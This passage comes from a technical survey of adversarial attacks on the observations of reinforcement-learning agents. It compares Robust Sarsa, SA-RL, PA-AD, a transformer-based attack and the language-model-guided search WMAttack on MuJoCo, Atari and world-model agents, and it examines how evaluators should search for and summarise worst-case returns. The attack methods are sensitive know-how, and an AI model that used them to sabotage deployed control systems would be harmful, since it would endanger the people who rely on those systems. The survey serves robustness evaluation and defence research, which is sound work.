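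Robust Sarsa (RS), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a replacement, does not depend on the agent's critic. The attacker freezes the agent, records its behaviour and trains a new $Q$ network on the recordings. (Sarsa is an older algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action.) The network's parameters $\theta$ minimise

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a)-Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

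The first sum trains the network to make each action's value equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum penalises the network if a tiny change to a recorded action $a_i$ produces a large change in its estimated value. Without this penalty, an attacker could exploit errors in the $Q$ network instead of weaknesses in the agent. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two sums. After training, the attacker uses the new $Q$ in the corrected formula above.

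RS can fail if the new network learns poorly. The network learns from recordings of the agent's own behaviour, so its estimates may be unreliable in states that the agent reaches only under attack. More fundamentally, even an accurate $Q$ describes what happens if the attacker does nothing after the current step, so at the first junction RS would send the agent to the safe 60. A trained agent's value function contains information about later rewards only for an agent that nobody attacks later, although Pattanaik and colleagues had argued that it already contains information about the worst sequence of actions.

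### Why the best attack solves an ordinary decision problem

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) based an attack on the fact that a fixed agent and its environment together form an MDP for the attacker.

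The attacker's state is the true state $s$, and its action is the altered observation $\hat s$. The agent responds by drawing an action from $\pi(a|\hat s)$, and the environment moves on from $s$. The attacker therefore faces the transition probabilities

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a),$$

and receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Because the agent's parameters stay fixed, these probabilities never change, and the attacker can treat the agent as one more part of the environment. By the standard theory of MDPs, an optimal attack exists under mild conditions. The return that it leaves the agent, $V(s)$, satisfies

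$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

This is the recursion from the 2020 paper. The $V(s')$ on the right is the value of the next state under continued attack, whereas the critic attack and RS use the next state's value without an attack. In the junction example, the recursion starts at the second junction, which has a value of 10 under attack. The value of the first junction is then the minimum of $10p+60(1-p)$ over $p$, which is 10 at $p=1$.

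Zhang and colleagues illustrated the result on a small grid in which an agent walks to a target and avoids traps. They stored the agent's policy in a table, so the attacker had no neural-network errors to exploit. The attacker could only make the agent observe a neighbouring cell instead of its true position. The agent easily reached the target without an attack, but it repeatedly walked into a trap under the best attack. An attacker who plans can therefore exploit a weakness in the policy itself.

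The argument holds only if the agent's response depends on the current observation alone. If the agent has a memory, the attacker's state must include what the agent remembers. When the agent had an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary one too.

### SA-RL, a trained approximation

Nobody can solve this recursion exactly for a MuJoCo robot, but an attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning instead. Sun and colleagues call this attack SA-RL. The attacker trains a neural network that takes the true state and outputs a perturbation. At each step, the attacker clips the perturbation to the budget, lets the agent act on the altered observation, and records the negative of the agent's reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the adversary's network to increase the total of these negated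 rewards. The attacker must be able to run the agent but doesn't need its gradients.

SA-RL reduced some returns far more than RS did. An ordinary agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had a return of 7,117 without an attack, 489 under RS and −660 under SA-RL. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return fell from 5,687 to 268 under RS and −872 under SA-RL. RS made these agents stop moving, whereas SA-RL made them move in the wrong direction.

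The best attack would give the exact worst-case return, but a trained adversary may not find it. Its network may be unable to represent the best attack, its training may settle on a poor one, and its strength varies with its training settings. Because the trained adversary is only one of the permitted attacks, the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst-case return. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason.

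In their own tests of seven agents on each of four tasks, RS did more damage than SA-RL to five of the 28 agents, even though they reported only the strongest of 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries for each agent. One HalfCheetah agent kept a reward of 2,709 under SA-RL but 2,170 under RS. The strongest of their adversaries gives only the lowest upper bound they found on an agent's robustness, although they wrote in an appendix that it "determines the true robustness of an agent".

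### How the ranking of Hopper agents changed in 2021

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on Hopper at a budget of 0.075, averaged over 50 episodes. SA-PPO, their 2020 training method, penalises changes in the policy under attack. Pattanaik's method trains the agent under the critic-based attack. ATLA trains the agent and an SA-RL adversary in alternation. MLP means an ordinary network without memory.

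| Agent | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ordinary) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Pattanaik's method | 2,755 | 2,265 | 2,681 | 1,395 | 1,219 | 291 |
| ATLA-PPO (MLP) | 2,559 | 2,153 | 3,497 | 1,679 | 2,329 | 976 |
| PPO (LSTM) | 3,060 | 2,410 | 2,705 | 2,397 | 811 | 784 |
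| ATLA-PPO (LSTM) | 3,487 | 3,474 | 3,524 | 3,081 | 1,567 | 1,224 |
| ATLA-PPO (LSTM) with SA regularisation | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,073 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 |

The agent trained by Pattanaik's method earned a return of 1,395 under MAD and 1,219 under RS, but only 291 under SA-RL. RS therefore overestimated its worst-case return by at least 928. The agent looked more robust than the ordinary one under RS (1,219 against 794), and even more robust than SA-PPO, yet it had the lowest return of all seven agents under SA-RL. An evaluator who had stopped at RS would have wrongly concluded that the method made this agent resistant to observation attacks. Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents mainly to cope with changes in physical properties such as mass and friction, so these results aren't a fair test of what they set out to do.

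The ranking of the top agents also changed. ATLA-PPO (MLP) had the highest return under RS, at 2,329, ahead of the LSTM version with SA regularisation at 2,244. Under SA-RL, their returns were 976 and 1,772, and the MLP agent dropped to fourth. The difference of 85 under RS is not meaningful because it is smaller than its standard error of about 150, whereas the difference of 796 under SA-RL is about seven times its standard error.

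An evaluator could have noticed this problem without SA-RL by comparing the two agents' lowest returns under attacks that need less computation. The MLP agent's return fell to 1,679 under MAD, which was a stronger attack on it than RS. The regularised LSTM agent's lowest return under these attacks was 2,073, under the critic attack. This comparison would have ranked the two agents correctly. The weakness of the agent trained by Pattanaik's method was harder to find, because none of these attacks brought its return below 1,219.

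The critic attack evidently helped the MLP agent, whose return rose from 2,559 to 3,497, or by about six standard errors, in the critic column. Random noise is not a consistent baseline either. In the 2020 paper, an ordinary Hopper agent with the same clean return and budget scored 2,915 under random noise, compared with 2,101 here. That gap is too large to be chance and suggests that the noise was generated differently.

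These figures describe one agent per method. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, ranked them by their lowest return under the random, critic, MAD and RS attacks, and ran SA-RL only on the median agent. That agent could be unusually weak or strong against SA-RL, so the table is better evidence about the attacks than about the training methods.

### PA-AD: choose the action, then compute the observation

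An SA-RL adversary must output one number for every component of the observation, which is 11 numbers for Hopper and 28,224 for an Atari game. Learning to choose that many numbers by trial and error is very slow. But an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, and a perturbation affects the game only through the action it causes.

Sun and colleagues used this to divide the attack into two parts. Their method, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), has a "director" that decides what the agent should do and an "actor" that computes an observation to make it do so. The attacker trains only the director, by reinforcement learning on the negated reward. For an agent that always takes its top action, the director names a target action $\hat a$ and the actor solves

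$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big].$$

If the bracket is positive, the agent takes the target action. If no permitted observation makes it positive, the agent takes a different action, and the director learns from the resulting reward. For continuous actions, the director sets target forces and the actor brings the agent's output as close to them as possible.

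If the agent draws its actions at random, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that attacks using only these furthest shifts always include at least one of the strongest attacks. The junction example shows why. With $q$ fixed, the return either rises steadily or falls steadily as $p$ moves across its range, so the lowest return is at one end. The same holds for $q$ with $p$ fixed.

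Sun and colleagues also proved that PA-AD produces the strongest permitted attack if its director is optimal and its actor solves its problem exactly. They acknowledge that neither PA-AD nor SA-RL is guaranteed to find that attack in large environments. The director may train poorly, and the actor may miss an observation that would have caused the target action. The actor in their experiments took a single FGSM step, and they note that a stronger search such as PGD could improve on this. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs white-box access to the agent.

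### Results on Atari and MuJoCo

The next table gives Sun and colleagues' results for DQN agents on five Atari games, averaged over 1,000 episodes. "Best action" is Huang and colleagues' attack.

| Game | Budget | Clean | Random | Best action | Critic | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
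| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

SA-RL, which could in theory find the strongest attack, did little more damage than random noise. On Pong it left the agent with 20 of 21 possible points, while PA-AD made the agent lose every point within the same budget. In all five games, the one-step attack from 2017 did more damage than SA-RL. An attack that plans correctly in principle can still be nearly useless if its training does not succeed. Both adversaries trained for 5 million frames, and SA-RL might have done better with more.

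PA-AD's advantage probably comes from its choice of targets rather than a more thorough search of each observation, because its actor took one gradient step while the critic and MAD attacks took ten. MAD may also have suffered from a poor search. PA-AD did not always beat attacks that need less computation by a large margin. On Seaquest, a version of the best-action attack with ten steps and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, left the agent with a score of 2,337, almost the same as PA-AD's 2,304.

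The Pong budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so this result, like Huang and colleagues' result at 0.001, assumes that the attacker can access the converted frame.

On MuJoCo, PA-AD lowered several of the upper bounds on worst-case return that SA-RL had set in 2021. On Hopper, the ordinary agent's return fell from 636 to 160, SA-PPO's from 1,076 to 856, and that of the regularised LSTM agent, the most robust in the 2021 table, from 1,772 to 1,232. On Walker2d, the regularised LSTM agent had scored 3,842 without an attack and 3,239 under the strongest earlier attack. It scored 1,224 under PA-AD, so the earlier evaluation had overestimated its worst-case return by at least 2,015. On Ant, SA-PPO's return fell from 2,511 to −1,296.

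The Hopper result also makes it unclear whether the ordinary agent is more robust than the one trained by Pattanaik's method. SA-RL had reduced their rewards to 636 and 291, respectively, which made it look as if the training had reduced robustness. But the PA-AD result puts the ordinary agent's worst-case reward at 160 or lower, and Sun and colleagues report no PA-AD result for the other agent.

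PA-AD was the strongest attack on 14 of 16 MuJoCo agents, but SA-RL did more damage to the other two. SA-RL reduced the ordinary HalfCheetah agent's return to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD. The other was a Hopper agent that Sun and colleagues had trained against PA-AD. Its return was 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL, so an evaluator who used only PA-AD, the newer attack, would have overestimated the agent's worst-case return by at least 992.

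### An attack with a memory

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adversaries such as SA-RL choose each perturbation without regard to earlier ones, which makes the attack less coherent. Their Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate each perturbation from the recent sequence of states, perturbations and actions. It processes short and long stretches of that history at once.

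The attacker first records attacks on the agent that use random noise or gradient methods such as FGSM. It then uses the recordings to train value networks that estimate each perturbation's advantage, or how much more it contributes to the attack than is usual in that state. The transformer then learns to reproduce the recorded actions, with guidance towards perturbations with a high advantage. This guidance is meant to let it learn from mediocre recordings, but the attack may still be weak if the recordings contain few damaging perturbations or the advantage estimates are wrong.

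The return signal that guides the transformer may be another weakness, because it can give a higher score to an attack that does less harm. The signal is the sum of $\log_{1/2} r_t$ over the steps, where $r_t$ is the agent's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attack that leaves the agent with rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 over two steps scores 2. One that leaves it with rewards of 1 and 0.125 scores 3, even though the agent's return is higher, at 1.125 compared with 1.

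He and colleagues tested AAT on Atari, the DeepMind Control Suite and a football simulation. They report that it matches or surpasses the main existing attacks, with an advantage of about 3 per cent over reward-based ones. That margin is small compared with the gaps between earlier attacks, so an evaluator would want to see it hold across separately trained adversaries. They also limit the overall length of each perturbation instead of the size of each component, so their returns are not comparable with those in the tables above.

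According to the MDP result, the strongest attack against a fixed agent without memory depends only on the current state, so knowing earlier perturbations cannot lower the worst-case return any further. History could still help by making a good attack easier to learn, or by supplying missing information if the agent has a memory or the current observation does not reveal the full state.

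## Searching for the strongest attack on each agent

The strength of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD depends on their training settings. If the learning rate is too high or too low, the adversary may end up barely stronger than random noise, and the agent will look robust. An evaluator therefore has to search over attack configurations (combinations of attack method and settings) and report the lowest return found. A search that is too small also overestimates robustness.

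### Strong settings against one defence are often weak against another

The search would take little compute if an evaluator could find good settings once and reuse them. Andam and colleagues tested whether settings can be reused by attacking each of six defences with the same 432 configurations of PA-AD.

Three of the defences are SA-Reg (Zhang and colleagues' penalty), ATLA (here called SA-ATLA) and PA-ATLA (ATLA with a PA-AD adversary). Radial computes limits on the network's output, then trains the policy against a pessimistic version of itself that makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as those limits allow. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst attack and steers the policy towards actions that keep this estimate high. Advis, the researchers' own method, estimates the worst-case return by reweighting the episodes that ordinary training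 already collects.

For each defence, they took the 5 per cent of configurations that left the lowest returns, or about 22 of the 432. They then compared these sets using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The similarity between two sets runs from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. Two sets of 22 configurations that share four have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.10. Two sets drawn at random would share about one configuration on average, for a similarity of roughly 0.03. Andam and colleagues found low similarity between the defences and concluded that an evaluator must tune the adversary separately for each one.

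Low overlap could also arise because an adversary's strength depends partly on the random seed used in its training. If many configurations are about equally strong, chance partly decides which of them reach the top 5 per cent, and even two searches against the same agent would overlap little. Comparing two seeds on one defence would show how much of the mismatch is due to chance, but Andam and colleagues report no such comparison. Whichever the cause, a short list of settings that worked on one agent is a poor test of the next. An evaluator needs new settings for each agent if settings fail to transfer, or several seeds for each setting if the mismatch is due to chance.

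### 2,328 attackers for each agent

The full evaluation covered three MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah at a perturbation budget of 0.15, Hopper at 0.075 and Walker2d at 0.05. The researchers trained each attacker against the agent it would attack, for 2 million steps with SA-RL and PA-AD and for up to 1 million with RS. In a companion study published the same month, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), they used the same search to test eight training methods and reported how much compute it took for each attack. The table lists what they varied.

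| Attack | Settings varied | Configurations | Attackers | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 6 learning rates, 6 weights on the penalty for sharp changes in value, 4 update speeds for the value network | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 5 learning rates for the policy and 5 for the value network, 2 exploration bonuses, 2 initial noise levels, 2 ways to keep within the budget | 200 | 600 | 275 |
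| PA-AD | 6 learning rates for the policy and 6 for the value network, 2 activation functions, 3 exploration bonuses, 2 limits on the size of each update | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |

The 2,328 attackers come from 776 configurations with three random seeds each. By the researchers' count, earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. The learning rate, which is the setting that most often makes training fail, ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005, or to 0.01 for PA-AD.

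The search takes about 1,382 CPU-hours for one agent and 8,292 for six agents in one environment. On a machine with 64 processor cores, the six would take more than five days. By comparison, training an SA-Reg agent takes about 2.2 hours. The 8,292 CPU-hours don't include the attacks that the researchers ran to decide which agents to report.

Andam and colleagues summarised each attacker's episodes by the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. This limits the influence of outliers, but in a robustness test the outliers may be the failures. Suppose an attack makes a walking robot fall at once in 20 per cent of episodes, reducing the return to 0, and leaves the return at 5,000 in the others. The mean return is 4,000, but the interquartile mean is 5,000, so the attack looks harmless.

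The interquartile mean can also make an agent look too fragile. Under its strongest attacker on Walker2d, the SA-Reg agent had an interquartile mean of 401 and a standard deviation of 2,097, so some episodes must have gone much better than 401. If every episode ended near either 401 or the clean return of 6,129, that standard deviation would imply that about one in six episodes was unharmed and the mean return was about 1,300. The rule that an attacked return is at least as high as the worst-case return applies to means, so an evaluator should report the mean as well.

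### What the search found

The next table gives each agent's clean return and its lowest return under any of the 2,328 attackers, with the attack that caused it.

| Defence | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, clean | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 (RS) | 3,555 | 1,129 (SA-RL) | 6,129 | 401 (SA-RL) |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 (RS) | 3,487 | 859 (RS) | 3,114 | 543 (RS) |
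| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 343 (SA-RL) | 3,261 | 869 (RS) | 6,132 | 222 (RS) |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 (SA-RL) | 3,106 | 615 (RS) | 5,781 | 1,624 (RS) |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 (SA-RL) | 3,317 | 596 (RS) | 6,403 | 185 (RS) |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 (PA-AD) | 2,600 | 1,569 (SA-RL) | 4,627 | 2,155 (SA-RL) |

Advis had the highest return under attack in all three environments, though it gave up some clean return on Hopper and Walker2d. Its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah was only 83 points. On Hopper, its lead over SA-Reg under the RS attack shrank from 250 points (1,613 against 1,363) at a perturbation budget of 0.075 to 37 points (1,116 against 1,079) at 0.1.

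RS, the oldest of the three attacks and the one that needs the least compute, was the strongest in 10 of the 18 cases. SA-RL was the strongest in seven and PA-AD in one. When Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD, it was the strongest attack on 14 of 16 MuJoCo agents. Too little tuning of RS in that earlier comparison could explain the difference, but the two comparisons used different agents, so the results do not prove it.

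It is also unclear which formula the new version of PA-AD used, because the paper gives two. The one in the main text moves the agent's action towards the director's target, as PA-AD should. The one in the appendix omits the target and only moves the action away from its normal value. The appendix formula is probably a misprint, because the returns varied greatly with the director's training settings, which would hardly matter if the director's choices had no effect.

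On Walker2d, which agent looks best depends on the attack. PA-ATLA beats Advis under both PA-AD and SA-RL, but under RS its reward is only 1,624, compared with 3,190 for Advis. An evaluator who ran all 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD attackers but not RS would have ranked PA-ATLA first.

### The companion study

The eight methods in the companion study were SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL alone, Radial and WocaR-RL each combined with SA-Reg, and three new methods. The new methods, called RaC, raise the weight of the robustness penalty during training when the agent is not robust enough and lower it when the agent is. The results for SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL alone are identical in the two papers, so the companion study is not an independent check on them.

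Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL raised its lowest return from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. The original WocaR-RL includes this kind of penalty, but the Advis comparison left it out to isolate each method's own contribution. WocaR-RL's low returns in the table above are therefore weak evidence of how the full method performs.

Advis also looks weaker next to the companion study's eight methods. On HalfCheetah, four of them kept more return than Advis, and the best kept 4,802. Four also did so on Walker2d, where the best, RaC-Radial, kept 4,644, more than twice as much as Advis. Advis stayed ahead of all eight only on Hopper. It ranked first in the other paper among methods trained without such combinations.

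Two of the new agents had a weakness that only one attack exposed. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's return was 3,108 under SA-RL and 2,667 under RS, but only 1,603 under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 4,681 under RS and 4,510 under PA-AD, but only 3,728 under SA-RL. Counting shared results once, the two papers cover 33 combinations of method and environment. RS gave the lowest return in 17, SA-RL in 12 and PA-AD in four. PA-AD took two-thirds of the computing time, but without it the evaluation would have overestimated RaC-Mono's worst-case return on Walker2d by more than 1,000 points.

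Andam and colleagues also corrected a small error in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the damage from an attack. The correct multiplier is $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this is 20,000 times the largest reward instead of 19,802, so the bound is still about as loose as before.

### Mean, median, minimum and CVaR

After a search, the evaluator has a list of returns for each agent and must reduce it to a single number. The mean and median are poor choices because most attack configurations are weak.

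The minimum is the lowest return on the list. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the strongest share $\alpha$ of the attackers. With $n$ attackers, and the returns in ascending order $J_{(1)}\le J_{(2)}\le\dots\le J_{(n)}$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha n,$$

with $k$ rounded to a whole number.

Suppose ten attackers leave agent P with returns of 200, 400 and, in the other eight cases, 3,000 each. The same ten leave agent Q with returns of 1,500, 1,700 and, in the other eight cases, 2,000 each.

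| Summary | Agent P | Agent Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,460 | 1,920 | P |
| Median | 3,000 | 2,000 | P |
| Minimum | 200 | 1,500 | Q |
| CVaR at 20% | 300 | 1,600 | Q |
| CVaR at 40% | 1,650 | 1,800 | Q |
| CVaR at 50% | 1,920 | 1,840 | P |

P looks better on average because eight of the ten attackers do it little harm, but an attacker who knows about the other two can reduce its return to 200. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern in a real comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent ranked first by both mean and median failed almost completely under its strongest attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never failed that badly.

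The ranking can depend on $\alpha$, as it does between 40 and 50 per cent in the example. On Walker2d, Advis had the higher CVaR up to about 2 per cent, and SA-Reg had the higher CVaR from there to 10 per cent, the largest value plotted. If the curves pool all the attackers, 2 per cent is about 47 of the 2,328. A few dozen attackers made the SA-Reg agent fail almost completely, but it withstood most of the others better than Advis did. The ranking also reversed on Hopper, by less, with agents trained by A3C. SA-Reg had the higher minimum, 992 against Radial's 955, but Radial had the higher CVaR at 5 per cent, 1,016 against 999.

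Andam and colleagues recommend a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad set of attacks also matters. A larger $\alpha$ needs some care, because the configurations in a grid are not a sample of the attackers that an agent will meet, and a capable attacker would choose the strongest configuration. The CVaR also depends on which configurations the grid's designer includes. If someone added ten useless attackers to the example, each leaving P with 3,000, P's CVaR at 20 per cent would rise from 300 to 1,650 even though the agent had not changed, while the minimum would stay at 200.

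For expected returns, the summaries always have the same order:

$$J^*_\epsilon\;\le\;\text{minimum}\;\le\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha\;\le\;\text{mean}.$$

The minimum is therefore the tightest bound on the worst-case return a search can give. CVaR is still useful alongside it because it depends less on one lucky training run or one noisy average. A minimum far below the CVaR at 1 or 2 per cent is also a sign that very few configurations reveal the weakness and that a smaller search would probably have missed it.

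### How many tries a search needs

The risk of missing a weakness is easy to calculate for a random search. Let $p$ be the share of configurations that are strong enough to reveal it. As with restarts, the chance that at least one of $b$ independent tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^b .$$

| Tries | Chance of success if 5% of configurations are strong | If 1% are strong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% |
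| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 28 | 76% | 25% |
| 56 | 94% | 43% |

If 5 per cent of attack configurations are strong, an evaluator needs to try 59 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding a strong one. If only 1 per cent are strong, the number rises to 299. If 2 per cent of attackers can break an agent, as may roughly be true of SA-Reg on Walker2d, an evaluator who tries 30 random attackers has a 55 per cent chance of finding none that can break it.

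Andam and colleagues compared grid search with random search by using the RS attack on PA-ATLA agents. They ran the full grid, then random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations from the same ranges. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid, but the larger ones came close.

The formula gives a similar result, since a search with 56 tries is very likely to find one of the top 5 per cent of configurations but more likely than not to miss the top 1 per cent. At the average time per RS attacker, 56 tries take about 22 CPU-hours, while the grid takes 172. Random search is a reasonable way to get near the minimum when computing time is short. It is less reliable for an agent like SA-Reg on Walker2d, where the few strongest attackers did far more damage than the rest. The comparison covers only one attack and one defence, and RS has just three settings to tune.

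The formula has two limitations. First, the evaluator does not know $p$, and the low overlap between defences suggests that it differs between agents. Second, a configuration counts as strong only relative to the others searched. If a programming error weakens all of them, even the top 1 per cent will be weak, and more tries will not help.

### WMAttack, a search that learns from earlier tasks

The second way to improve a search is to raise $p$ by making better guesses. Seven tries have a 30 per cent chance of success at $p=5\%$ and a 79 per cent chance at $p=20\%$, which is higher than the chance from 28 tries at $p=5\%$. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise $p$ by using information from earlier searches and the current one.

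Their targets are world-model agents, which learn to predict how the environment will change and use what they have learned to choose actions. Most experiments use one such agent, DreamerV3, on 26 Atari games and 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The search chooses from five attack families. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. FAB searches near the boundary where the agent's decision changes. Square Attack tries changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradients. PhysCond-WMA targets world models specifically. The main Atari comparison omits Square Attack because it takes too long.

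A configuration also includes the number of steps, the perturbation budget and an allocation rule, which assigns either equal effort to every observation or more effort to those where the agent is more confident.

The search works as follows:

1. Run the agent without an attack, and summarise its internal states, predictions, actions and rewards as a vector.
2. Compare this vector with those of earlier tasks, and retrieve the configurations that worked on the most similar ones.
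3. Have a small language model propose further configurations, with the retrieved ones as a starting point.
4. Try each candidate for a few episodes and score it.
5. Run the most promising candidates again for more episodes to confirm their scores.
6. Give the scores and a description of what went wrong or right back to the language model, and repeat from step 3.

The score, or utility, of a configuration $c$ is

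$$U(c)=D+0.25\,F-0.15\log(1+T)-0.05\,V .$$

$D$ is the normalised reward drop, the lost return divided by roughly the clean return. $F$ is the action flip rate, the share of decisions that the attack changes. $T$ is the running time, and $V$ measures how much the return under attack varies between episodes.

Because the search penalizes running time, it may not select the attack that produces the lowest return. With natural logarithms, doubling a long running time lowers the utility by about 0.10, so a slow attack must reduce the return by about an extra tenth of the clean return to beat one that runs in half the time. In 13 of the 26 Atari games, another attack family had caused a larger drop in return than the configuration WMAttack selected. An evaluator who wants a bound on the worst case should use the utility to guide the search but report the lowest return found.

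Guo and colleagues also show that feedback raises $p$, and with it the chance of success in the next batch, if it moves the search towards a distribution that favours strong attacks more than the current one does. They state that feedback is not guaranteed to meet this condition, since noisy trials can move the search the wrong way.

### How much stronger its attacks were

Guo and colleagues compared WMAttack with random search and with a search modelled on Claudini, a system in which a language model develops attacks on other language models. The Claudini-style search uses feedback but does not retrieve configurations from earlier tasks. All values in the table except the hit rate are averages over tasks.

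| Tasks | Search | Reward drop | Action flip rate | Hit rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Random | 0.446 | 0.377 | 53% | 73 |
| Atari | Claudini-style | 0.497 | 0.400 | 54% | 77 |
| Atari | WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.660 | 88% | 106 |
| Control Suite | Random | 0.352 | 0.721 | 18% | 59 |
| Control Suite | Claudini-style | 0.319 | 0.705 | 17% | 55 |
| Control Suite | WMAttack | 0.682 | 0.800 | 49% | 120 |

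On these averages, an evaluator who relied on random search would have reported about half the damage WMAttack found. One game, Private Eye, raises the Atari average considerably, but WMAttack also caused the largest drop in 24 of the 26 games and 18 of the 20 control tasks.

WMAttack's advantage may not come entirely from better guesses. It ran for about 40 per cent longer than the other searches on Atari and about twice as long on the Control Suite. All the searches could choose the perturbation budget, so part of WMAttack's advantage may also come from choosing larger perturbations. Its Atari result is from the best of six language models. With the other five, the average drop was between 0.715 and 0.916, which is lower but still well above the two alternatives. Model size made no consistent difference.

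The hit rate is harder to interpret. It is the share of combinations of task and attack family in which a search reached 90 per cent of its own final best utility. Because the target depends on each search's own result, searches that find only weak attacks can still have a high hit rate. The target also makes little sense when the final utility is negative, since 90 per cent of −0.20 is −0.18, which is higher than the final best. Guo and colleagues say negative utilities are why their attacks on IRIS, another world-model agent, have a hit rate of zero despite an average reward drop of 0.55. They report no random search on IRIS or the other two agents they added, so those results show that the agents are vulnerable but not that WMAttack searches them better than random search does.

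The searches did not vary the number of restarts, although more restarts could strengthen these attacks. Guo and colleagues name restarts among the settings that WMAttack searches, but according to their appendix, the number is fixed for each run and is the same for all methods. The listed search space contains only the budget, the number of steps and the allocation rule. If the fixed number of restarts was too low, all three searches would have missed the same stronger attacks.

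### Which parts of WMAttack help

Guo and colleagues tested what retrieval and feedback contribute by removing each on Atari. The table shows the results after the first round and at the end.

| Variant | First drop | Final drop | First utility | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and feedback | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.397 | 0.020 |
| Retrieval only | 0.744 | 0.645 | 0.245 | −0.046 |
| Feedback only | 0.445 | 0.349 | 0.048 | −0.325 |
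| Neither | 0.687 | 0.615 | 0.214 | −0.048 |

The full version's final drop is 0.665 here and 1.034 in the main results because this average covers all 104 combinations of game and attack family, while the main results use one family for each game.

Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieval and feedback complement each other. The full version ranked first, but adding feedback to the version with retrieval increased the final drop by only 0.020. Among the versions without retrieval, the final drop was 0.349 with feedback and 0.615 without it. This gap was already there after the first round, when there was little or no feedback to use, so much of it must come from something else, such as chance or how each variant generates its first candidates.

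Without retrieval or feedback, WMAttack still reaches a final drop of 0.615. This is well above the 0.446 of random search in the main comparison, even though the 0.446 counts only one selected family per game. Most of WMAttack's advantage over random search therefore seems to come from something other than retrieval and feedback, possibly the language model's proposals or larger perturbation budgets.

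In every variant, the final drop is lower than the first. A search that keeps its best attack should never get worse, so the two columns can't both show the best result so far on the same scale. Longer runs in the confirmation stage would lower the utility through the time penalty, but not the drop. One possible explanation is that short trials overstate an attack's strength, because the search picks the candidates that did best over a few episodes, partly by luck, and their scores fall when it runs them for longer.

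The hit rates support the same conclusion. WMAttack reached its target in 91 of the 104 Atari combinations, but only 50 ended with a positive utility, so in at least 41 combinations some trial must have scored higher than the final best. Whatever the cause, the first column can't support a claim about the agent's robustness, and the final column is the safer estimate of what these attacks can do.

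## Why defences look strong against attacks fixed in advance

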